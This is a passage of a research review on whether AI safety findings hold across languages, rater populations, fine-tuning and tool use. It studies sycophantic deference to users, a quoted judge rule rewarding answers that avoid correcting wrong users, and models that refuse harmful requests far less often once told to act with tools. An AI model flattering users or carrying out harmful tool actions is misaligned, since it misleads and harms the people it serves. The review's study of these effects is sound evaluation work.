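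The effect may therefore have more to do with how users phrase their claims than with Indian culture. In *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026) tested this more directly in English and several variants of Spanish and Portuguese, varying the user's stated credentials separately from the register of the prompt. For some models, a sophisticated tone produced more deference than stated credentials did. Sycophancy also differed significantly between variants of the same language, so a single rate for Spanish may not apply to every Spanish-speaking country. For the Hindi comparison, a useful next step would be to make the English prompts more formal too and see whether sycophancy rises by a similar amount.

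Translating an objection can also change how much pressure it puts on a model. *Imperative Interference* (2026) found that the same instruction affects models differently in different languages, and argues that a command carries more force in some languages than in others. In Pokharel and Agrawal's emotional appeal, the English user says "It means a lot to me that you reconsider", while the Japanese user says roughly that it would be very helpful. This difference in wording is unlikely to be the main reason for Qwen's low rate of giving way in Japanese, because GPT-5.4 mini received the same prompts and gave way about as often in Japanese as in English.

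### Agreement with opinions

Sycophancy is harder to test with opinions than with facts because agreeing with an opinion isn't necessarily sycophantic. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) tested three older commercial models on 353 opinions about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. Each prompt attributed the opinion to a friend and asked for the model's stance. The table shows how often the models agreed.

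| Model | English | Arabic | Chinese | French | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.1% | 20.7% | 8.2% | 11.9% | 4.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.8% | 45.3% | 17.8% | 17.6% | 24.6% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.0% | 35.7% | 42.8% | 43.3% | 34.8% | 2.0% |

Language clearly affected the answers, even though all six languages are high-resource. Claude endorsed 10% of the opinions in exactly one language, compared with 31% for Gemini and 33% for GPT. That language was Arabic for most of these opinions in Claude and GPT, and Chinese for nearly half of them in Gemini.

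This is a doubtful measure of sycophancy. A model could reasonably endorse some of the opinions, such as that men and women should have equal rights. The opinions endorsed only in Arabic were mainly anti-feminist or anti-abortion. If a model agrees with these in Arabic and rejects their opposites, it is expressing a different view in Arabic, which is closer to the problem of local norms than to flattery. Pairing each opinion with its opposite would distinguish this from sycophancy, in which the model would agree with both.

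### Indirect disagreement

People in some cultures tend to disagree indirectly, and a test designed around how English speakers disagree could misclassify this as agreement. *Pushback in a Haystack* looked at how seven models phrase corrections in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, using 537 false statements per language. In some prompts, the user asked whether a statement was true, and in others, a student or professor mentioned it while asking for search terms or papers. A model judge then labelled phrases in the answers as explicit refutation, indirect objection, praise or confirmation. Native speakers had checked the judge on a sample.

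When the user was a student or professor, the models objected to the false statement in 65.3% of answers. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of the answers that objected did so only indirectly. One Hindi answer offered to correct "one small thing". The models mixed objections with praise or confirmation in 29.4% of all answers, usually putting the approval first.

These habits only partly match local manners. Research on politeness does describe communication in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba as more indirect than in English or German. But five of the seven models used praise most often in Hindi, even though compliments are reportedly more restrained in South Asian cultures than among speakers of American English.

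An indirect objection is only good enough if readers notice it. In the same study, 300 speakers of English, German and Chinese rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's answer. In English and German, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. After an indirect objection, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate 28.7% of the time and German speakers 28.6%. Explicit refutation raised these figures only to 46.7% and 43.8%, perhaps because the answers were long and the correction took up just two or three lines.

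Chinese speakers responded differently. Only answers that first affirmed the statement and then objected indirectly changed their ratings significantly. This may mean that they are better at recognising a polite correction. But each combination of language and answer type had only about 25 people, and the Chinese speakers were more educated on average. The study left out Hindi and Yoruba speakers because the models' text in those languages often sounded unnatural.

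So counting a vague correction as a partial failure is reasonable for English and German readers, but the evidence doesn't support doing so for Hindi or Yoruba readers.

Indirectness can't explain the results of Pokharel and Agrawal or of Sattigeri, because the models they tested chose from fixed options. It could affect Shah and colleagues' scores, because some of their disagreeing answers are blunt, such as one that begins "I cannot agree with that." If speakers of a language rarely disagree so directly, a model may assign the translated sentence a low probability, and the agreeing answer could score higher for that reason alone.

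It also isn't settled whether models are more sycophantic in Hindi or in English. *Pushback in a Haystack* cites Palnitkar and colleagues (2025), who found that models corrected false health-related queries more often in Hindi than in English.

### Remedies that use prompts

Pokharel and Agrawal tested four prompts meant to reduce sycophancy. One told the model not to change its answer just because someone disagrees, and another attributed the objection to other people. The other two asked the model to reason briefly before answering, one step by step and the other in English. The table shows the change in true sycophancy in percentage points, first for TruthfulQA and then for Global MMLU.

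| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to give way | +3.5 / −4.0 | −13.1 / −26.0 | −16.4 / −14.2 |
| Objection from other people | +1.8 / +13.5 | −19.1 / −11.3 | −5.3 / +0.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −22.0 / −28.0 | −24.9 / −32.9 | −14.7 / −13.2 |
| Reasoning in English | −22.6 / −22.9 | −26.7 / −34.1 | −18.2 / −16.4 |

They conclude that reasoning works better than instructions. This is clearly true for Llama and fairly clearly true for Qwen, but in GPT-5.4 mini the plain instruction did about as well as reasoning. The prompt about other people is a weak example of an instruction, since it adds pressure by telling the model that others think the answer may be wrong and asking it to reconsider. This pressure may be why the prompt made Llama more sycophantic.

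Reasoning in English was only slightly better than step-by-step reasoning in most cases, so most of the benefit seems to come from reasoning at all. On Global MMLU, part of the benefit may also come from better knowledge, because reasoning in English raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy before any objection from 79.5% to 87.8%. The results in the table are averages over six high-resource languages, including English, so they show that the prompts work in a multilingual test, but not that the prompts work equally well in each language. They also provide no evidence about low-resource languages such as Khmer.

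*Pushback in a Haystack* tested an even simpler remedy in a wider range of languages, including Yoruba. The researchers started each model's answer with "Wait a minute", either in English or in the language of the prompt, and let the model continue. Both versions could make models object to false statements more often, and both reduced praise and confirmation. But models sometimes also objected to true statements. Developers would therefore need to measure false objections in each language, much as they need to measure over-refusal alongside refusals.

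### Remedies that use training

Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, trained models to choose explicitly between three actions before answering: asking for clarification, going along with the user, or contradicting the user. Another model played the user and sometimes hinted at a wrong answer. Each conversation earned a reward:

$$R = \eta\,\text{acc} - \alpha\,n_{\text{clarify}} - \beta\,n_{\text{counter}} - \gamma\,s$$

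Here $\text{acc}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $n_{\text{clarify}}$ and $n_{\text{counter}}$ are the numbers of clarification requests and contradictions, and $s$ is 1 if the answer adopts the user's hint. The penalty $\beta$ applies only if the user gave no misleading hint, and $\gamma$ only if the user did. With $\eta$ and $\gamma$ both at 1, adopting a wrong hint scores −1, while contradicting it and answering correctly scores 1. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a correct answer that contradicts a user who gave no hint scores only 0.5, which discourages the model from learning to contradict everyone.

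For each training question, the researchers sampled 64 conversations, found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward, and trained the model on the best conversation with that sequence. The model also learned to set the four weights itself for each question, so it could be more accommodating about matters of taste than about facts.

The models were trained on English conversations and tested in eleven languages. The next table shows how often they adopted the user's hint on a general knowledge test, before and after training.

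| Model | English | Multilingual version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44% → 12% | 59% → 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% → 8% | 54% → 12% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50% → 9% | 59% → 13% |

The relative reduction was 73% to 82% in English and 75% to 78% in the multilingual test, so the training seems to have transferred almost fully. Both reductions may be overstated, because the researchers selected test questions on which a model had already adopted the user's hint, and almost any change to the model would lower the rate on such questions. Since this affects both results, the comparison between them is more reliable than either reduction alone.

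The paper's average mitigation rates are also hard to reconcile with the table. The mitigation rate is the share of previously sycophantic answers that are no longer sycophantic, and the paper reports an average of 53.7% for Llama and 29.8% for Gemma. The table's fall from 44% to 12% would require a rate of at least 73%. The figures may come from different sets of questions.

A further experiment added 600 training examples in Italian, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. Afterwards, Llama chose the same action in English and Italian for 88% of questions, up from 34%, but in English and Swahili for only 68%, up from 15%. This shows that a model can learn to behave more consistently across languages it was trained in, but not that training in English alone produces that consistency.

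None of these experiments repeats the method that Wei and colleagues used in 2023, which Shah and colleagues say has been evaluated only in English. The closest comparison is a DPO baseline in Ranaldi and Pucci's study. Like Wei and colleagues' method, it used synthetic data, but the data were correct and flawed proofs rather than questions in which a user's opinion is irrelevant to the truth. The baseline reduced sycophancy somewhat less than Ranaldi and Pucci's own method. For the multilingual tests, they report a "substantial decrease" with DPO, but don't make clear whether sycophancy or the benefit of the training decreased.

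The 2023 method might work in French or Japanese but not in Khmer. Even in English, the training made Wei and colleagues' smallest model worse. A larger model that handles Khmer poorly might also get worse, so a replication should check what the model can answer in each language before measuring whether it defers to the user.

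## Whether the result depends on who rates the answers

The tests so far changed the language, the prompts or the local norms. Researchers can also hold these constant and change only the raters. In preference optimisation, raters influence the model only by choosing the better answer in each pair, so a new group matters only if it chooses differently often enough to change what the model learns. People disagree a great deal about which answers are safe, but this disagreement seems to have had a much smaller effect on trained models so far, although the training experiments provide little evidence about differences between countries.

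### How much safety ratings differ

In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) asked people in the United States and India to rate 990 conversations between users and a chatbot. They collected 40 ratings per conversation on each of 24 safety questions, while most projects collect three to five. For about a quarter of the conversations, the raters split almost evenly, with 15 to 25 votes on each side.

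If 60% of all raters consider an answer unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will still call it safe 35% of the time, and a majority of five will do so 32% of the time. Many safety labels in smaller datasets may therefore depend on who was on the panel.

The researchers found significant differences between US and Indian raters, and US raters agreed with one another more than Indian raters did. If the paper's distance measure is the share of entries that differ, as is usual, two US raters answered about one of the 24 questions differently per conversation on average, compared with more than two for a pair of Indian raters. But the raters came from two recruitment pools, and US raters in the smaller pool differed from one another almost as much as Indian raters in the larger one. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the pools, though the smaller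 one had only 12 raters from each country.

Individual raters also changed their minds. Of the 19 people who took part twice, four months apart, 11 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times. One did so 3,199 times, or for at least 13% of the answers that person could have given twice. Some of the disagreement between any two groups will come from this inconsistency.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) released a larger collection of such ratings, including 350 conversations that every member of a US panel rated. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed these together with the earlier ratings. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. With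 350 conversations to choose from, chance alone would produce a few gaps this large, so the example is only an illustration. The statistical analysis of all 252 raters is better evidence. It showed strong combined effects of race and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Comparing raters by race or gender alone could miss these effects.

Homan and colleagues excluded 31 raters as unreliable, and one of the warning signs was disagreeing unusually often with the other raters. They checked these raters' answers by hand before removing them. Still, screening for disagreement can remove people who hold unusual views along with people who aren't paying attention.

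Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to separate the reasons raters disagree. A rater may have misunderstood the task, the safety policy may be vague, or people may have different values. The first problem calls for better rater training, the second for clearer wording, and the third for a decision about whose view should count.

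Their method fits a simple statistical model to each rater's past labels. The model learns a weight for each of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, which measures how strongly that concept pushes the rater towards "unsafe". It treats a text as safe unless its concepts add up to enough evidence of harm. Researchers can compare two raters' weights to see where they follow different rules, without asking the raters to explain themselves. The models predicted AI raters' labels with more than 80% accuracy, and the team also applied them to the human ratings in DICES. But the method can't fully separate disagreement caused by vague policies from disagreement caused by different values, because making a vague rule precise often means choosing between values.

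### Answers too similar to reveal a preference

Two groups of raters with different values can still produce the same training data if the answers they choose between are too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by surveying nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values.

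The survey used two dimensions from earlier research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to personal autonomy ("self-expression"). People's preferences varied widely within every country and centred roughly on the balanced answers. But the 21 language models leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expression values when they answered in English, and their answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

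Some of the variety among people is probably noise. Each person's score on a dimension came from around seven choices, so even people with identical tastes would have scored somewhat differently. But noise can't explain why all the models leaned the same way.

The Bradley–Terry model shows why this matters for preference data. Suppose a user writes about struggling with a loss, and a rater compares two replies that may or may not mention faith. The probability of choosing the first is

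$$p = \sigma\big((q_1 - q_2) + b\,(s_1 - s_2)\big)$$

$q$ is a reply's general quality, $s$ is 1 if it is religious and 0 if it is secular, and $b$ is how much the rater prefers religious replies. If a religious and a secular reply are equally good, a rater with $b = 1$ chooses the religious one 73% of the time and a rater with $b = -1$ chooses it 27% of the time. But if two equally good replies are both secular, $s_1 - s_2$ is zero, so $b$ has no effect and both raters choose at random. Adding more raters doesn't change this.

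The answers sampled from a model often leave out some values. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival answer 30% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

Combining answers from several companies' models may not help much either. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models more than 2,000 everyday dilemmas and told them to recommend one course of action. Even on dilemmas where people split evenly, a model asked repeatedly gave the same advice more than 90% of the time on average. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time.

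Zhang and colleagues then tested what models can learn from such data. They used prompts from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which collected preferences from 1,500 English-speaking people in many countries, including census-representative samples from the UK and the US. A model judge relabelled the answers as if every rater held one value, such as a preference for tradition. Fine-tuning on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, hardly moved models towards that value, and their win rates stayed close to chance. Win rates rose to about 70–90% when the models were fine-tuned on the deliberately varied answers instead.

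The simulated raters were more consistent than real people would be, and the same judge chose the training labels and graded the results, so the experiment doesn't show how well models would learn real preferences. Even so, it shows that recruiting diverse raters isn't enough. If a replication with new raters produces the same model, the raters may agree, or there may have been little in the answers to disagree about.

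### Training on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested whether differences between raters affect the trained model. They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender on five scales, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. The answers were therefore probably more varied than those of an ordinary chat model.

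Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For example, if half of the women called an answer toxic, about 45% of the men would. The paper describes this as men rating answers 18% less toxic, which isn't the same thing. Conservative and Black participants rated answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did.

The researchers then ran DPO on each group's ratings separately, using the same number of ratings per group, and repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the average gaps, with each measure on a scale from 0 to 100.

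| Ratings used for training | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal rather than conservative | Emotional awareness | 4.9 points higher |
| White rather than Black | Emotional awareness | 4.6 points higher |
| Women's rather than men's | Toxicity | 3.5 points lower |

(The paper's introduction gives 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 points.) All three gaps are statistically significant, so the raters seem to affect the result. But the effect is fairly small. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 24.2 points, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. The seven models were trained on ratings from the same participants, so similar results across the models don't show that a new sample of men and women would produce the same gap.

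GPT-4o mini graded all the answers, scoring toxicity from 0 to 1 and emotional awareness as yes or no. Two people checked 50 answers and agreed with its grades 85% of the time on average. Grading errors would cancel in the comparison if they affected both models equally, but 50 answers are too few to show whether they did.

Using GPT-4o mini as the grader also makes the results for emotional awareness hard to interpret. Black and conservative participants saw more emotional awareness in the original answers, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. These participants may have accepted a wider range of answers as emotionally aware, so that training on their ratings gave the models a less demanding standard. Alternatively, GPT-4o mini's scores may be closer to how White and liberal raters judge emotional awareness. In that case, the lower scores wouldn't mean that the models served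 Black or conservative users worse. Asking members of each group to compare the trained models would help distinguish these explanations.

Country had no statistically significant effect on any of the five scales. This is some evidence that ratings are stable between the two countries, but weak evidence that country doesn't matter. For toxicity, the 95% interval for the German participants runs from about 20% lower odds to 7% higher odds, which includes a difference as large as the one between men and women. The United States and Germany are also both rich Western countries. The researchers didn't train separate models on US and German ratings, so the experiment can't show whether the small difference in ratings would affect a model.

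Other results also suggest that average ratings differ little between countries. In the reward-model tests, native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish initially agreed with most of the English labels. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people within each country disagreed widely. A developer who adds raters from a second country but recruits only young, urban graduates may therefore get less varied ratings than one who recruits more broadly in a single country.

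### Majority votes and other ways to combine ratings

How researchers combined the ratings mattered more in this experiment than which group gave them. About three people rated each answer, and in 85% of cases they did not all agree. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling these disagreements.

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −24.2 points |
| Average rating for each answer | −22.9 points |
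| Majority vote | −15.8 points |
| One rating chosen at random | −14.6 points |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −3.9 points |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than taking a majority vote. This 8.4-point difference is more than twice the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. The researchers conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information about safety and that majority voting suppresses minority views.

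A simpler explanation, the amount of training data, could account for much of this. Keeping every rating provides about three times as many training examples as keeping one rating per answer. The unanimous set is smaller still, at roughly 260 of the 1,761 answers, which could easily explain why it had so little effect.

Averaging leaves one rating per answer, as majority voting does, so it is a fairer comparison. It did nearly as well as keeping every rating, which suggests that the problem is mainly how majority voting works with a small panel and a five-point scale. Three raters can easily give three different ratings, such as 1, 4 and 5. No rating then has a majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random, so the result for majority voting is close to the result for choosing a random rating. The average of 1, 4 and 5 rounds to 3, which at least reflects all three opinions.

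A developer with only a few ratings per answer should probably still keep or average them. But the experiment doesn't establish that minority views caused the difference, since averaging can also dilute a minority view. If nine raters see nothing wrong with an answer and the only Dalit rater recognises it as a threat, the average rating will still look safe. A test of the researchers' explanation would use the same number of training examples in every condition and vary only whether the minority ratings were included.

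Larger panels would make it easier to study such cases. Along with their survey, Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment, a separate dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. It includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people rated, so researchers can see how opinions divide on a single prompt. PRISM and Anthropic's older HH-RLHF dataset have only one rater per prompt.

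### Whether human feedback rewards flattery

Raters may also explain why models became sycophantic in the first place. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five AI assistants and looked for its source in HH-RLHF, whose comparisons are all in English and come from 115 raters. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the raters' choices:

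$$p(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they are equal. The weight of that feature is $\alpha_i$. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of the raters' choices, but the effect was modest. With everything else equal, no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also favoured truthful answers.

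A further test used 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers usually preferred a helpful correction to a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception, but they did so less reliably when the misconception was hard to spot. The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time.

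Using this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. The model became less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem with best-of-n selection, but more likely to do so with reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues therefore concluded only that human preferences are probably part of the cause.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, retested this explanation on HH-RLHF and on two datasets with different raters, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users compare answers from different models. A model judge scored how far each answer agreed with the user, from a strong challenge to explicit validation, and labelled whether the user's claim was valid.

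The table compares the preferred answer with the alternative. The gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
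| Overall gap | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Gap on contested moral claims | +14.7 points | +19.6 points | +3.3 points |
| Gap on invalid moral claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the difference between the overall gaps comes from ties, where neither answer was more agreeable than the other. When one answer was more agreeable, raters chose it 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. If the Community Alignment raters had chosen it 59% of the time, the gap there would have been only about 5 points, because 70% of the comparisons were ties. So a little over half of the difference from HH-RLHF comes from the answers being compared rather than the raters' preferences.

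The results for invalid moral claims are the most relevant to flattery. On these claims, Chatbot Arena users strongly favoured agreement when they should have been corrected, while Community Alignment raters didn't. The paper reports only groups with more than 100 comparisons, and even if these groups had only just over 100, chance would be unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 26 points. Community Alignment's figure of −2.3 is weak evidence that its raters preferred to see users corrected, because the true value could easily be zero.

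In HH-RLHF, the gap was much smaller for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. This fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' view that raters often reward agreement when it is appropriate. But a model trained on such data could still learn that agreeing with users earns a high score in general, including when they are wrong.

The original finding therefore partly replicates. A mild preference for agreeable answers appears in two datasets with different raters and almost disappears in a third. The retest measured only existing preferences and didn't train any models on them, so it can't show how much training on each dataset would increase sycophancy. It also doesn't explain why sycophancy varies between languages.

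### Why the datasets differ

The more international raters in Community Alignment may be less susceptible to flattery, but the three datasets also differ in several other ways that could explain the result.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Crowdworkers | Visitors to a public website | Hired raters in five countries |
| Task | Choose the more helpful answer, as if they had written the request | Vote on answers to their own request | Choose the best of four answers |
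| Answers on offer | Two | Two, usually from different models | Four; on the first turn, three express different values |

Whether raters made the claim themselves may matter more than their nationality. Chatbot Arena users judge answers to their own messages, so an agreeable answer flatters the voter. Community Alignment raters wrote some of their prompts but received others from the researchers, and people probably find it easier to accept a correction of somebody else's opinion. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' test of misconceptions also judged claims that weren't their own, and they mostly preferred corrections.

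The requests also differ. People who visit a website to compare chatbots probably make different moral claims from people a company pays to hold conversations. Language differs too, since 66% of the comparisons in Community Alignment aren't in English. A model judge might detect polite agreement less reliably in Hindi than in English, which could produce some of the ties.

Researchers could separate these causes by giving several groups of raters the same pairs of answers and the same instructions. For example, Community Alignment raters in India and the United States could judge pairs from Chatbot Arena. If they also favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, the answers or requests would be the likely cause. If they didn't, researchers could ask them to rate answers to their own messages, to test whether being the user explains the difference.

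Some of the pressure towards agreement doesn't come from human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, using a model as the judge instead of people. Claude Opus wrote the judge's grading instructions from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, one set of instructions emphasised the value and another emphasised its opposite. Models trained with instructions emphasising the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained with the opposite instructions, and the rate was higher for all 20 values. But the researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and for 20 randomly chosen values the direction of the difference varied.

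One of the judge's instructions was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A developer who replaces human raters with a model judge therefore has to check the grading instructions as carefully as they would choose the raters. Sycophancy can also increase after training. In the same study, placing a short user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

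### Reward models for individual countries

If raters in different countries do have different preferences, a developer could train a separate reward model for each country. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) did this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, using the PRISM data. They started with a general reward model and continued training it on preferences from one country at a time.

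Their method focuses on comparisons in which the country's raters disagree with the general model, because the others teach it little that it doesn't already know. It then gives less weight to strong disagreements, which may be mistakes or extreme views:

$$W = \min\big(e^{(r_+ - r_-)/\beta},\ 1\big)$$

Here $r_+$ is the general model's score for the answer the local rater preferred, $r_-$ is its score for the rejected answer, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls. With $\beta = 1$, a comparison gets a weight of 0.37 if the general model scores the preferred answer 1 point below the rejected one, and 0.05 if it scores it 3 points below.

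The table shows how often each version of one reward model chose the answer that a country's raters preferred, averaged over the seven countries.

| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| General model, without further training | 58.6% |
| Trained on all of the country's preferences | 62.1% |
| Trained only on disagreements | 46.9% |
| Disagreements, with strong ones given less weight | 62.7% |
| The same, with tuned settings | 63.4% |

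Training only on disagreements made the model worse than guessing, presumably because every example taught it to reverse its earlier judgement. Adding the weights fixed this. The method's main benefit is that it used only a third to a half of the data. On average it was just 1.3 points more accurate than ordinary training, although the gap reached nearly 7 points in Mexico without the tuned settings.

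The best version also remained close to the general model. On separate test comparisons representing each country's distinctive preferences, it chose the local raters' answer only 29% of the time. Oh and colleagues don't think a higher figure is necessarily better, because a model that always followed the minority of local preferences that are unusual could become extreme. But giving less weight to strong disagreements may remove the most important cultural differences. A Mexican rater who firmly rejects an answer that the general model rates highly could be making a mistake or expressing a widely held local norm, and the formula treats both cases the same way.

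It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to culture. PRISM's conversations focus on values and controversial subjects, so a general reward model might improve after training on any country's PRISM data. The published comparison doesn't include a model trained on Canadian preferences and tested on Mexican ones. If that model did as well as one trained on Mexican preferences, the gain would come from the type of conversation rather than the country.

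PRISM's raters all speak English, so those from Mexico or Chile may not represent most people there. Zhang and colleagues also found that many of the answers PRISM's raters compared expressed similar values, which limits what any reward model could learn from them about local preferences. Repeating the experiment with the Italian, Brazilian and Indian raters in Community Alignment would avoid both problems, because they compared more varied answers and many did so in their own languages.

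## From general chat to medicine, tool use and groups of agents

Most of the experiments so far tested models in general conversation. Changing the domain can change a safety result even if everything stays in English, partly because what counts as harm changes too. SORRY-Bench, an English safety test, counts some medical, financial and legal advice as a failure, but a model built for a clinic has to give medical advice. Harm also depends on the user's role. Opening a patient's record is routine for that patient's doctor but a privacy breach for a stranger. Tools add another risk, because people can ignore a harmful answer, but a tool call can send money or delete a file immediately.

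### Fine-tuning for a new purpose

Companies often adapt a general model to their own field by fine-tuning it on more examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects safety in two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned the models on Dolly and Alpaca, two public sets of 14,624 ordinary questions and answers, with no questions about safety. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. They then gave each resulting model the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench.

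The unsafe response rate rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset, but the increase varied. After four passes through Dolly, Llama's rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. A developer who trained and tested the model once could have got either figure. The same uncertainty applies to the multilingual experiments that used only one training run per condition.

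New content seems to cause most of the increase. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, the rate rose far less. However, the experiment may not be measuring lost safety training. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to versions that had only been pretrained. If the researchers used those versions, part of the increase would come from the models learning to follow requests of any kind.

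Fraser and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which chat models became less safe after harmless fine-tuning, so the basic finding doesn't depend on this study. One of these experiments used school maths problems to fine-tune Llama 2. GPT-4o mini was an exception, becoming safer when the researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service, probably because the company adds safeguards. Dolly and Alpaca are general datasets, so these results don't show how much fine-tuning on medical or legal examples would reduce safety.

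In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared fine-tuning on general data with fine-tuning on coding data. They first trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on 3,000 synthetic examples of compassion for animals. They then fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general examples from Dolly and another on 5,000 coding examples, all in English. A model judge scored the copies on ANIMA, a test of reasoning about animal welfare with 30 questions in English and 84 in other languages.

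| Fine-tuning | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| Helpfulness (Dolly) | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| Coding | 65.2% | 48.6% |

Helpfulness training lowered the score by about 41% both in English and in the other languages. Damage from English training can therefore transfer to other languages, just as safety gains can. Coding data preserved the values only with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning lowered the English score from 60.2% to 30.3% with coding data and to 15.4% with helpfulness data.

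Helpfulness training may also have made the model worse in general rather than less compassionate. On ANIMA's control questions, the Dolly copy scored 22%, compared with 56% before fine-tuning and 78% after coding training. A broader test of moral reasoning gave inconsistent results. The coding copy led by 25.5 percentage points in an English-only run, but by 2.8 points on the English questions in a run that also included Malay and Hindi. These results all come from one study of one small model.

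### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

An agent in these studies is a language model that can call tools, such as a program that opens a database or makes a payment. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests in several settings. They started with ordinary chat, then added a prompt that described the model as an agent but gave it no tools, which changed little. Next they made suitable tools available but asked for a reply in text, and finally they told the model to carry out the request. The table shows refusal rates.

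| Model | Chat | Tools available | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

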